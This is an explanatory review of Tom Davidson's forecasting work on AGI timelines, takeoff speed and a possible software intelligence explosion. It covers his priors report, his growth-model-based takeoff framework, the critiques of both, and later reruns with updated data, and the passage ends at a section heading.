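# Tom Davidson's Research on AI Takeoff, 2021 to 2025

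## Davidson's path and the 2021 report on when AGI might arrive

Tom Davidson is a researcher who works on how soon artificial intelligence will match people at cognitive work, how fast it will improve around that point, and who could gain power from it. Forecasts of how soon this will happen are called AI timelines. They usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. "Takeoff" is the stretch of progress around and beyond that level. On his website, *Tom Davidson*, he describes the question of takeoff speed as how long it will take to get from broadly human-level AI to superintelligent AI. Takeoff speed can vary independently of timelines. AGI might be fifty years off and then lead to superintelligence within months, or it might arrive soon and improve slowly for decades.

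Davidson took up these questions at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Its main funder is the foundation Good Ventures, according to Berger (2025) in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander put Open Philanthropy's wealth at $20 billion, probably most of the money in AI safety. If AGI might come soon, more of that money should go to AI risk and less to everything else, and Open Philanthropy described Davidson's job as an input into that choice. This was why it ran "worldview investigations", long reports on the big uncertain questions behind its grants. They typically took more than a year and ended with a slow round of expert review, according to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. One of them was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, which estimated how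 much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI system, partly by analogy with the human brain. Davidson's first report took the opposite approach to the same question, leaving out almost everything about how AI works.

Davidson has a master's degree in physics and philosophy from Oxford. He taught science at a comprehensive school and worked as a data scientist at an education start-up before joining Open Philanthropy in January 2020. The *Journal of Democracy* still listed him there in October 2023. He later worked as a research scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute. By March 2025 he was publishing from Forethought, a small research group that he and three others founded in mid-2024. His papers on a software intelligence explosion and on AI-enabled coups come from there.

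### Laplace's rule and what is wrong with it

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Davidson imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns the number of AI researchers, the amount of computing power in use, and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by a certain year. That probability is a "prior", a starting point that other evidence can then change. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. He chose 2036 as the main date because Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, had written in 2016 that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving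 within twenty years.

The obvious tool is Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed a fixed but unknown chance *p* each day and treated every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the outset. The resulting estimate is the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. By the end of 2020, people had tried to build AGI for 64 years without success, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021. The chance of sixteen more years of failure is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20%.

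This estimate is too high because the rule starts out too optimistic. Applied in 1956, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that quickly, though some of the people at Dartmouth may have been very hopeful. The initial optimism still inflates the later estimate, because only the 64 failures lower it. The early forecasts also depend on an arbitrary choice of unit. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade drops from 91% to 83%; if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

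### Four inputs instead of one rule

Davidson kept the machinery and opened up the settings that Laplace's rule fixes without discussion. There are four:

- the first-trial probability, written 1/*N*, which is the chance that the very first trial succeeds;
- the number of virtual successes, *v*, which controls how quickly failures wear that first estimate down;
- the start time, before which failure tells us very little about the chances later on;
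- the trial definition, meaning what counts as one attempt (a calendar year, to begin with).

After *n* failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

E(*p*) = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*).

Laplace's rule is the special case *N* = 2, *v* = 1. Davidson's central case is *N* = 300, *v* = 1 and a start in 1956. For 2021, the formula gives a chance of AGI of 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of no AGI in any of the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. So the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%, which is about a fifth of what Laplace's rule gives.

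Virtual successes are the least intuitive of the four. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 1/100 a year and then sees fifty years of failure. With *v* = 0.1, the estimate falls to 1/600, which looks like an overreaction, since fifty failures are not very surprising at those odds. With *v* = 1 it falls to 1/150, and with *v* = 10 only to 1/105. Davidson found values between 0.5 and 1 the most reasonable. Using one virtual success also makes the first-trial probability easy to interpret, because 1/*N* then means even odds of success within the first *N* − 1 trials. Choosing 1/300 therefore amounts to guessing in 1956 that AGI was as likely as not to take more than 299 years.

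Someone who starts there learns little from the wait. Sixty-four failures take the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364, whereas under Laplace's rule they take it from 1/2 to 1/66. This cuts against a common argument, that people have been promising AGI since the 1950s and it therefore cannot be close. On Davidson's numbers the failure so far cannot by itself push the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. A lower figure has to come from having thought, before anyone tried, that the job would take many centuries. (Or from looking at the actual state of AI, which the method rules out.)

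The start time matters less than one might expect, for the same reason. Moving it to 2000 raises the central estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Moving it to 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always wanted to automate their work, lowers the estimate to 0.2% if every year counts equally. But far less technological progress happened in an ancient year than in a modern one. When Davidson weighted each year by its estimated progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as 139 trials, and the estimate was about 3%.

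### Where 1/300 comes from

The result therefore depends mostly on the first-trial probability. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

The reference class Davidson trusted most was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. He listed eleven successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. Because the list left out fields that failed, he lowered his estimate to a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which corresponds to 1/300. An optimistic reading of the same class gave 1/50, and the lowest value he thought defensible was 1/3000. He used the second class to check the method. If researchers in 2020 were pursuing about ten transformative technologies, and it would be surprising for even half of one to arrive in a decade, then the annual chance for each should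 be below 1/100. The third class was technology that transforms work and society. Assuming that history contains two such events gave a ceiling of 1/130. The fourth class was notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. This class had the best data of the four but resembled AGI the least.

Davidson called all of these arguments "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His preferred range for the first-trial probability, 1/1000 to 1/100, gives a 1.5% to 9% probability of AGI by 2036. Reviewers proposed other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality or turning lead into gold, and the method provides no way to decide which belong. The first-trial probability is also supposed to be what someone would have estimated in 1956, but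 Davidson chose it in 2020, knowing that AGI had not arrived. In an online discussion of the report, he accepted that this might have lowered his range, in which case the calculation counts the same 64 years without AGI twice.

### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. The justification comes from a model of research by the economist Charles Jones:

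d*A*/d*t* = δ*LA*^φ.

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* the number of researchers, δ a constant, and φ a measure of how much past progress helps or hinders further progress. If φ is below 1, as the evidence on twentieth-century research suggests, then *A* grows as a fixed power of total researcher-years. Each 1% increase in that total therefore raises *A* by a constant percentage, and Davidson assumed that each such rise has the same unknown chance of producing AGI.

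To keep the two definitions consistent, he set the new first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical rate would get the same forecast as before. He took the typical rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of the effective research workforce in the United States from 1930 to 2014. AI had been growing at about 11%, judging by the number of published papers. In a rough reconstruction, 11% growth makes each calendar year count as about two and a half years of typical growth, so the 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 failures and the next 16 as about 40 new attempts. Forty out of 498 is 8%, which matches Davidson's central figure.

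The third definition uses compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a system. Each trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used. To compare compute with research, Davidson relied on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. The compute needed had halved about five and a half times while total AI research roughly doubled, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. GPT-3, the largest system as of September 2020, had cost around $4.6 million to train. The chance of AGI by 2036 would be 7% if the largest training run that year cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion.

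He averaged these results with three estimates from biology. In one, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in its first thirty years, around 10^24 operations. The other two use the far larger amount of computation in evolution, about 10^41 operations, and count failures only after AI systems reach 10^21 operations, which excludes almost all the failures since 1956. The average came to 15%. Davidson admitted that this step departs somewhat from the spirit of the exercise. The person in isolation was not supposed to know how much computation AGI needs.

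For the overall forecast, Davidson assigned initial weights to the different versions and to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then updated them using Bayes' rule. Versions under which AGI was likely by 2020 lost weight because it had not appeared.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (calendar year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start time | 1956 | mostly 1956 (15% weight on 2000) | mostly 2000 (20% weight on 1956) |
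| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

The central estimate of the chance of AGI rises only from 8% by 2036 to 20% by 2100, partly because Davidson assumed the boom would end. After 2036, the number of researchers grows at 4% a year instead of 11%, and spending on the largest training run stays flat at $1 billion. The median arrival date falls after 2100, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes. (Davidson sits on Epoch's board and commented on that explainer.) Open Philanthropy's other reports gave earlier dates. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a median of about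 thirty years for Cotra's report and a significantly shorter one for Davidson's own compute-centric report of 2023.

When the forecast allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, raising the first-trial probability for 1956 past a certain point lowers the forecast made in 2020. Suppose the calendar-year version starts with 80% of the weight and impossibility with 20%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, including impossibility lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 6.3%. With 1/10, it lowers the chance from 18% to 5.9%, because 64 failures are so unlikely at those odds that the weight on impossibility rises to 67%. Davidson took the size of that change as a strong reason to avoid first-trial probabilities above 1/20.

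### The reviews and Davidson's defence

AI research is unlike a series of coin tosses with a fixed chance of heads, because later work builds on earlier work and nobody could have produced AGI in 1957. Davidson discussed this objection at length in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who jointly reviewed the report, and again in the report's Appendix 12.

Davidson answered that the model's inputs amount to a probability distribution over how much effort AGI will take, whether or not research resembles a series of coin tosses. With one virtual success, the chance that AGI arrives on exactly the *n*th trial is about β/(β + *n*)², where β is *N* − 1. This distribution starts low, falls slowly and has a very long tail. Davidson argued that any other sensible distribution would change the probability for 2036 by less than a factor of two, provided it kept the same view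 of how hard AGI is, the same response to failure and the same forecasts of research inputs. As a test, he split AGI into independent parts that researchers must all complete, which removes the implausible early probabilities. With two parts, and the chance of AGI within the first century held at 25%, the probability for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%.

The defence supports the shape of the curve but not its height, which still depends on that 25% and the reference classes behind it. The agreement between the models also depends on not knowing how many parts remain. In one case in Davidson's appendix, three independent parts are known to be unsolved after 64 years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 1%, even with a first-trial probability of one half for each part. A little knowledge of how far the field has got can therefore outweigh everything else in the calculation. Davidson himself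 did not consider the argument conclusive.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern had a more basic objection, to the use of a single probability measure. Such a measure assigns a probability of one half both to a coin known to be fair and to a coin of wholly unknown bias, though an observer knows much more about the first. Halpern granted that spreading weight over many versions dealt with this to some extent. The published range of 1% to 18% probably conveys the uncertainty better than the 8% does. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), began by criticizing the presentation, saying that a good mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the introduction, while a poor one leaves the reader to dig for them. The version of the report published three months later has the main inputs in a table near the top.

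A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the framework useless because there is no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. Davidson had already addressed part of this objection by choosing the first-trial probability to fit the odds over decades, so using months instead of years as trials doesn't change the result. Whether those odds are meaningful still depends on whether the reference classes are.

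### The same sum at the end of 2026

The following calculation, which is not Davidson's, extends his central calendar-year case to the end of 2026, assuming that no system has met the 2021 definition by then. With 70 failures and ten years left, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 10/379, or about 2.6%. Six years earlier it was 16/379. The forecast has fallen by more than a third during a period of very rapid progress in AI because the formula updates only on whether another year has passed without AGI. The chance for 2027 alone is 1/370, or about 0.3%.

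Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's November 2026 report "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot". Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task people can typically do. That is an easier target than Davidson's, which is to match any human at virtually everything for no more money. But the difference in definition cannot explain much of the gap between 65% and 0.3%. Davidson listed insensitivity to small changes in the definition of AGI among his framework's weaknesses, and the same loose reference classes would give Minimal AGI much the same odds. Most of the gap comes from evidence that Legg has and the person in isolation does not.

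In 2021 Davidson expected this blind spot to cause the opposite error. He warned that the near-term probabilities were too high because the best systems were then far from AGI, and calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would cut the central forecast for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. He also wrote that the more confidence readers have in direct evidence about AI, the less they should rely on the report. By late 2026 there is a great deal of direct evidence. The report's finding that a long history of failure is weak evidence against AGI arriving soon has probably held up best.

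### The report on explosive growth

In his second report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, published in June 2021, Davidson examined whether the world economy might grow by more than 30% a year before 2100, roughly ten times the recent rate. Income per person in the United States has grown at a very steady pace for 150 years, which counts against the idea. But many growth models predict an acceleration if machines can replace workers, because more output then funds more machines, which do more research and raise output again. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was plausible this century but far from certain. The report made semi-endogenous growth theory central to his work. In these models, research effort drives progress, but each further improvement is harder to find, as in the Jones equation with φ below 1. He later applied them to AI software in the 2023 takeoff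 model and the 2025 intelligence-explosion papers.

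## The 2023 model of how fast AI would take off

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses this growth theory to estimate how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The paper weights each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that switching to AI would be profitable and that an organisation could do it within a year if it prioritised it. There must also be enough chips to run a copy of the AI wherever a person now does the work.

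The 20% starting line is somewhat arbitrary. A single success such as driverless cars could take AI past 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year and workers received about half of it, so AI at the 20% line could add roughly $10 trillion a year. Estimates of the AI market at the time ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so Davidson inferred that AI could not yet automate even 1% of cognitive tasks.

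The method divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do a fifth of them. The speed is how quickly the effective compute in the largest training run grows. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If better algorithms let a developer train the same system with half as many operations, each operation provides twice as much effective compute.

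Much of this comes from Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra started from a range of guesses about the computing power needed with 2020 algorithms, then assumed algorithms and hardware would improve at steady rates until a training run was large enough. Davidson kept Cotra's range with small adjustments (his median for AGI was 10^36 operations) but made progress depend on research spending. He also added a feedback loop, in which AI that falls short of AGI does some of the research that leads to AGI and some of the economic work that funds it. Epoch AI programmed the result, the Full Takeoff Model, and built a website where anyone can change the inputs.

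### The distance from 20% to 100%

Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AGI would take 10,000 times as much compute as training AI that can do 20% of tasks. That is a gap of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and he thought anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. In his central scenario, the less capable AI takes 10^32 operations to train with those algorithms, and AGI takes 10^36.

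Progress in language models suggests a wide gap. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that it might take two jumps of that size, or about 5 OOMs, to get from 20% to 100%. Trends in test scores also implied that language models would solve some language benchmarks about 4 OOMs before others, and jobs differ more than benchmarks do.

Evidence from human brain size suggests a much narrower gap between the training compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them. People with brains 10% larger score about 5 IQ points higher on average. If that relationship held all the way up, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, surely enough to get from 20% of tasks to all of them. A model ten times larger needs between 10 and 100 times more training compute, so the gap would be 1 or 2 OOMs. Davidson called this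 extrapolation heroic. A worse problem is that it treats intelligence as a single scale. Computers already beat people at some tasks through memory, speed or practice while failing at others. Davidson noted in his companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, most of it in farming, by methods that come nowhere near automating the rest.

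The difficulty of automating part of a job also narrows the gap. The tasks in a job depend on one another, and firms usually take decades to reorganise work so that a machine can do a fifth of it. If AI is improving too fast for that, a system may have to be almost good enough to do the whole job before it is useful for any of it. But some work may require training on projects that last months, where a system learns far less from the same amount of computation, and this would push the gap above 5 OOMs. The figure of 4 is a compromise between these arguments, and Davidson said that the evidence informed it only weakly.

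### The speed, and eight years from a simple sum

Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

Their growth rates therefore add together. Davidson estimated each rate for the period after the world "wakes up" to AI's value, which he assumed would happen once AI could automate about 6% of tasks.

Davidson fitted semi-endogenous growth models to past data on software and chips. The models give about 5 doublings of operations per dollar for every doubling of the total money ever spent on chip research. For software, the figure is about 1.25. If cumulative spending on software research grows at 25% a year, software improves at 25 × 1.25, or about 31% a year, and doubles every 2.2 years. Chip performance per dollar doubles about every three years at first and then grows faster, because a rise in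 annual research budgets takes years to show in the cumulative total. World spending on AI chips also doubles about every three years. Companies can also devote a larger share of the world's chips to a single training run, and he guessed that this share would triple each year until it reached a ceiling.

Together these add about 0.7 OOMs a year at first and 0.4 once the share stops rising. Over a gap of 4 OOMs the average is about 0.5 a year, so takeoff lasts eight years. The full model also includes complications such as the time it takes to upgrade chip factories and the waste when many researchers work in parallel, and it gives about twelve years. Both figures assume that developers only demonstrate the AI and nobody puts it to work.

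### How automation shortens the wait

Using AI to automate tasks cuts the twelve years to about five. Suppose AI automates a fraction *x* of all tasks. People move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets 1/(1 − *x*) times as much labour. If AI's output on the automated tasks rises by at least that factor, total output rises by the same factor, so automating half of all tasks doubles output.

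There may soon be far more AI copies than there were workers, so that output on the automated tasks runs well ahead of the rest. How much this helps depends on whether plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Economists describe this with a parameter, ρ, which is negative when scarce tasks hold everything back. With unlimited AI labour, output rises by

[1/(1 − *x*)]^(1 − 1/ρ).

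Davidson guessed that ρ is −0.5, based on evidence he considered weakly relevant. This value makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks then multiplies output by between 1.25 and about 2, automating half by between 2 and 8, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64, depending on how many AIs are running.

The same formula applies to research. Automating half of AI research at least doubles the research done in a year, though later problems are harder, which offsets some of the gain. Better AI then automates more of the research, and in the simulations this loop makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster. The model limits these gains because some tasks need physical machinery that neither people nor AIs can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGI with no additional machinery would raise world output only about sixfold and chip research about a hundredfold. In software research, the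 computing power available for experiments plays the same role as machinery, and it became the main point of dispute over his 2025 papers.

### From one scenario to ten thousand

The five-year estimate comes from a single set of best guesses. Epoch also ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, with inputs drawn at random from Davidson's ranges. They redrew any set of inputs implying that existing AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This ruled out wide gaps when the training requirement for AGI was low, so the median gap fell to 3.3 OOMs and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened the median takeoff to about three years.

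| Years from 20% to 100% | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations, all cognitive tasks | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Simulations, AI software and chip research | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Davidson's own view, all cognitive tasks | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |

All these figures assume that AGI arrives by 2100. Takeoff within AI research lasts longer because AI passes the 20% mark there earlier. Davidson's own distribution is wider because he allowed for sudden jumps that the model cannot represent and for practical delays that it leaves out.

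The simulations put the median date for full automation at 2043, ten years earlier than Bio Anchors did, and gave a 20% chance that it would come by late 2032. Davidson's 2021 report had given AGI an 8% chance of arriving by 2036. In the central scenario, help from earlier AI systems accounts for about six years of the difference from Bio Anchors, and faster growth in spending for about two.

Davidson also expected developers to make up for smaller training runs by letting a model "think" for longer. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved results as much as using a model 30 times larger. Including this trade-off shortened his best-guess timeline by about five years. Developers did begin using computing power in this way around 2024, and Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, dates a sharp acceleration in the length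 of task that AI can complete to about the same time.

Davidson's best guess for the time from AGI to superintelligence was less than a year. By the time anyone can train AGI, there should be enough chips to run many copies of it, increasing the labour going into software research more than tenfold. Software efficiency was already doubling roughly once a year on some measures, so the first doubling after AGI might take a month or less.

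### Why easier AGI means a faster takeoff

The amount of computation needed for AGI affects takeoff speed more than any other input. If AGI needs only 3 OOMs more effective compute than the largest existing system, the gap between 20% and 100% must be smaller than 3 OOMs. AGI would also come while companies were still using a small share of the world's chips for any one training run, so they could cross much of the gap by raising that share. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 operations, the median date for full automation moved to 2033 and the median takeoff shrank to 1.7 years. He reported that it was hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI required at least 10^38 operations.

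For a fixed level of difficulty, however, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner. With a wide gap, AI that can speed up research arrives earlier and has longer to help. Davidson found that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed AGI by about three years.

### Objections to the model

Many AI safety researchers thought 10^36 operations was far too high, and some preferred figures around 10^30. Davidson responded by rerunning the model with 10^31. The rerun shows what follows if the critics are right, but the model cannot show whether they are, because the requirement comes from Bio Anchors' comparisons with brains and evolution.

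The model also leaves out data. Davidson acknowledged the omission and thought it could make his estimate wrong in either direction, depending on how quickly developers can produce good training data and practice environments. The supply of high-quality data was not doubling every one to three years, as computing power was.

The model also doesn't include any delay between building an AI and using it. Davidson expected little delay inside AI companies, which don't need customers' trust to use AI in their own research, but much more elsewhere. In his post, he guessed that takeoff, AI's progress from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, would take about three years. He guessed that the actual use of AI would take about ten years to spread from 20% to over 95% of tasks, provided that the AI does what people want.

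Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of this style of forecasting, expected a new approach to AI that nobody could describe as a more efficient use of computing power. The aeroplane was a comparable change, since no amount of money could have bought a working one in 1900, but by 1920 people could buy them. Davidson gave about a 6% chance of a jump around human level worth more than ten years of ordinary progress. He also argued that takeoff could be very fast without such a jump, and gave about a 15% chance that it would take less than a year if progress is smooth. As of early 2026, Alexander judged that the kind of shift Yudkowsky expected had not happened.

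Computers took decades to pass through the range of human ability in chess, Go and draughts, which suggests a slower takeoff. Davidson replied that investment grew more slowly in those fields and that the programs did not help to improve themselves. He also pointed out that the range from amateur to champion is much wider than the range among people who are paid to play. This last reply seems the best, since the report is about paid work, but Davidson still listed the problem as needing more research.

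### The input that was most wrong

Davidson assumed that the software for training AGI had been doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years, or improving by about 32% a year. He took the figure from Cotra, who started from OpenAI's finding that training efficiency on ImageNet had doubled every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test but not yet for transformative AI. Davidson called the assumption conservative and warned that a faster rate would make AGI arrive two to five years sooner.

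Later estimates are much higher. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, doubling in under five months. Epoch's figures, which Alexander cites, are threefold a year for algorithms and 10.7-fold for effective compute as a whole. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At 10.7-fold, it grows by slightly more than one OOM a year, so crossing a gap of 4 OOMs would take just under four years instead of eight, before any help from AI.

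John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch's figures in 2025 and got AGI around 2030. Faster growth alone moved the central forecast from about 2040 to 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research, which implied a training requirement nearly 4 orders of magnitude below Davidson's.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the leading AI developer Anthropic, has since reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This is compatible with Davidson's framework, because effective compute includes both software and chips. But it makes the forecast depend mostly on algorithmic progress, the input that Cotra and Davidson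 estimated worst, and makes the ceiling on the share of chips matter less than Davidson expected.

On the rough assumption that software has improved sixfold a year since 2020, a run of 10^26 operations in 2026 is equivalent to about 5 × 10^30 operations with 2020 algorithms. That is a twentieth of what Davidson's central scenario requires for AI that can do 20% of tasks, and half of the 10^31 that his alternative scenario requires for AGI itself. The choice between those two requirements therefore matters no less than it did in 2020.

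The feedback loop that Davidson added to Bio Anchors had barely begun to take effect when Alexander reviewed the forecasts in February 2026. By November, the evaluation group METR was trying to measure it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80% of a recent speed-up in the company's research to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) puts the share below half, arguing that Anthropic would also have bought more computing power to test its researchers' extra ideas.

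### Later models and the argument about long timelines

Epoch's GATE model kept most of Davidson's structure. It estimates the training requirement using the same kind of reasoning as Bio Anchors, divides research into tasks, and uses a gap between 20% and 100% automation to determine how much of that research AI can do. With median inputs, it predicts AGI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

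The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a model that keeps Davidson's use of effective compute and the feedback from automated research but drops the comparison with brains. It estimates the effective compute required by extending METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The model's first milestone is AI that can do all of a company's coding, and the next is AI with the judgement to choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher. Unlike Davidson's model, it leaves out the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. In December 2025, using inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its builders, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of fully automated coding, and a 43% chance that it would arrive within three. Lifland's own estimates were 30% and 60%, partly because he allowed for the automation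 that the model omits.

As the expected date of AGI moved closer, critics faulted Open Philanthropy's older reports for making it look too distant. Some safety researchers had complained at the time that the funder's timelines were two or three times as long as their own, and the LessWrong discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* revived the argument in December 2025. Critics suspect that the authors adjusted uncertain inputs until the answer sounded reasonable. Karnofsky had defended Cotra's method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set limits on the date. That defence doesn't help much, since, by Alexander's account, Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as the median forecast of early 2026.

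The charge applies more to Bio Anchors than to Davidson's report, which moved the median ten years closer and raised his probability of AGI by 2060. But both reports used a slower rate of software progress than most of the measurements they had, and both said so. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

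## Whether AI that does AI research would set off a software intelligence explosion

In the 2023 model, automated research improved both software and chips. People who doubt that AI progress could become explosive often point out that chip factories take years to build. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson asked whether software progress would keep accelerating if the stock of chips stopped growing once AI could do all the work of AI research and development. They call such AI ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation) and the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here means every source of AI progress except more computing power, including data and fine-tuning as well as algorithms. Regulators would find such an explosion hard to control because most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking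 chips.

Eth and Davidson thought some initial speed-up was very likely. The chips that trained ASARA could afterwards run millions of copies of it. They guessed that with that many researchers, software efficiency might double every month or two instead of every six months. Progress would then keep accelerating only if better software added researchers faster than the remaining improvements got harder to find.

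### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Suppose one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AIs. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two AIs need three months to write the next six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write the eighteen after that, so progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and in theory efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

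Eth and Davidson capture the difference in one number, *r*, the returns to software R&D. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. (An improvement in capability counts as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies.) One more doubling of software therefore means multiplying total effort by 2^(1/*r*), and each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But twice as many researchers are now doing the work, so each doubling takes

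2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. Above *r* = 1 the doublings get shorter, and below it they get longer.

If one doubling of software takes 30 days and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next three take 41, 55 and 74 days. Even with this slowdown, software improves about thirtyfold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson thought might be similar to the yearly progress from software and chips combined at the time. If *r* is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into about twelve weeks, so *r* must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits.

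### What the evidence says about *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before ASARA exists, because people already do AI research. Epoch compared the efficiency of image-recognition software with the number of researchers in the field and got a median estimate of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates elsewhere were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

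These studies measure how much less computation it takes to get the same result. They leave out gains from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work in steps). A developer can also use a more efficient training method to build a more capable model instead of an equally capable one with less computation. Eth and Davidson therefore raised their estimate of *r* to between 1 and 4.

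They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because the data come from years when computing power was growing fast. Researchers could run more experiments each year and find easy improvements that worked only at sizes nobody had tried before. Neither advantage would continue with a fixed stock of chips. The final range includes values on both sides of 1, and the paper calls an explosion only "at least decently likely".

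Training runs are another possible obstacle. The largest took months, which is hard to reconcile with software that doubles every few days. Eth and Davidson answered that better prompting, scaffolding and short rounds of fine-tuning need no long training run. Developers could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times more efficient, the next run can take a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute. As long as each run is shorter than the last, retraining delays an explosion without preventing it. But gains used to shorten runs can't also go toward better models, and Eth and Davidson accepted that this might make it impossible to keep *r* above 1.

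### How much progress would fit into a year

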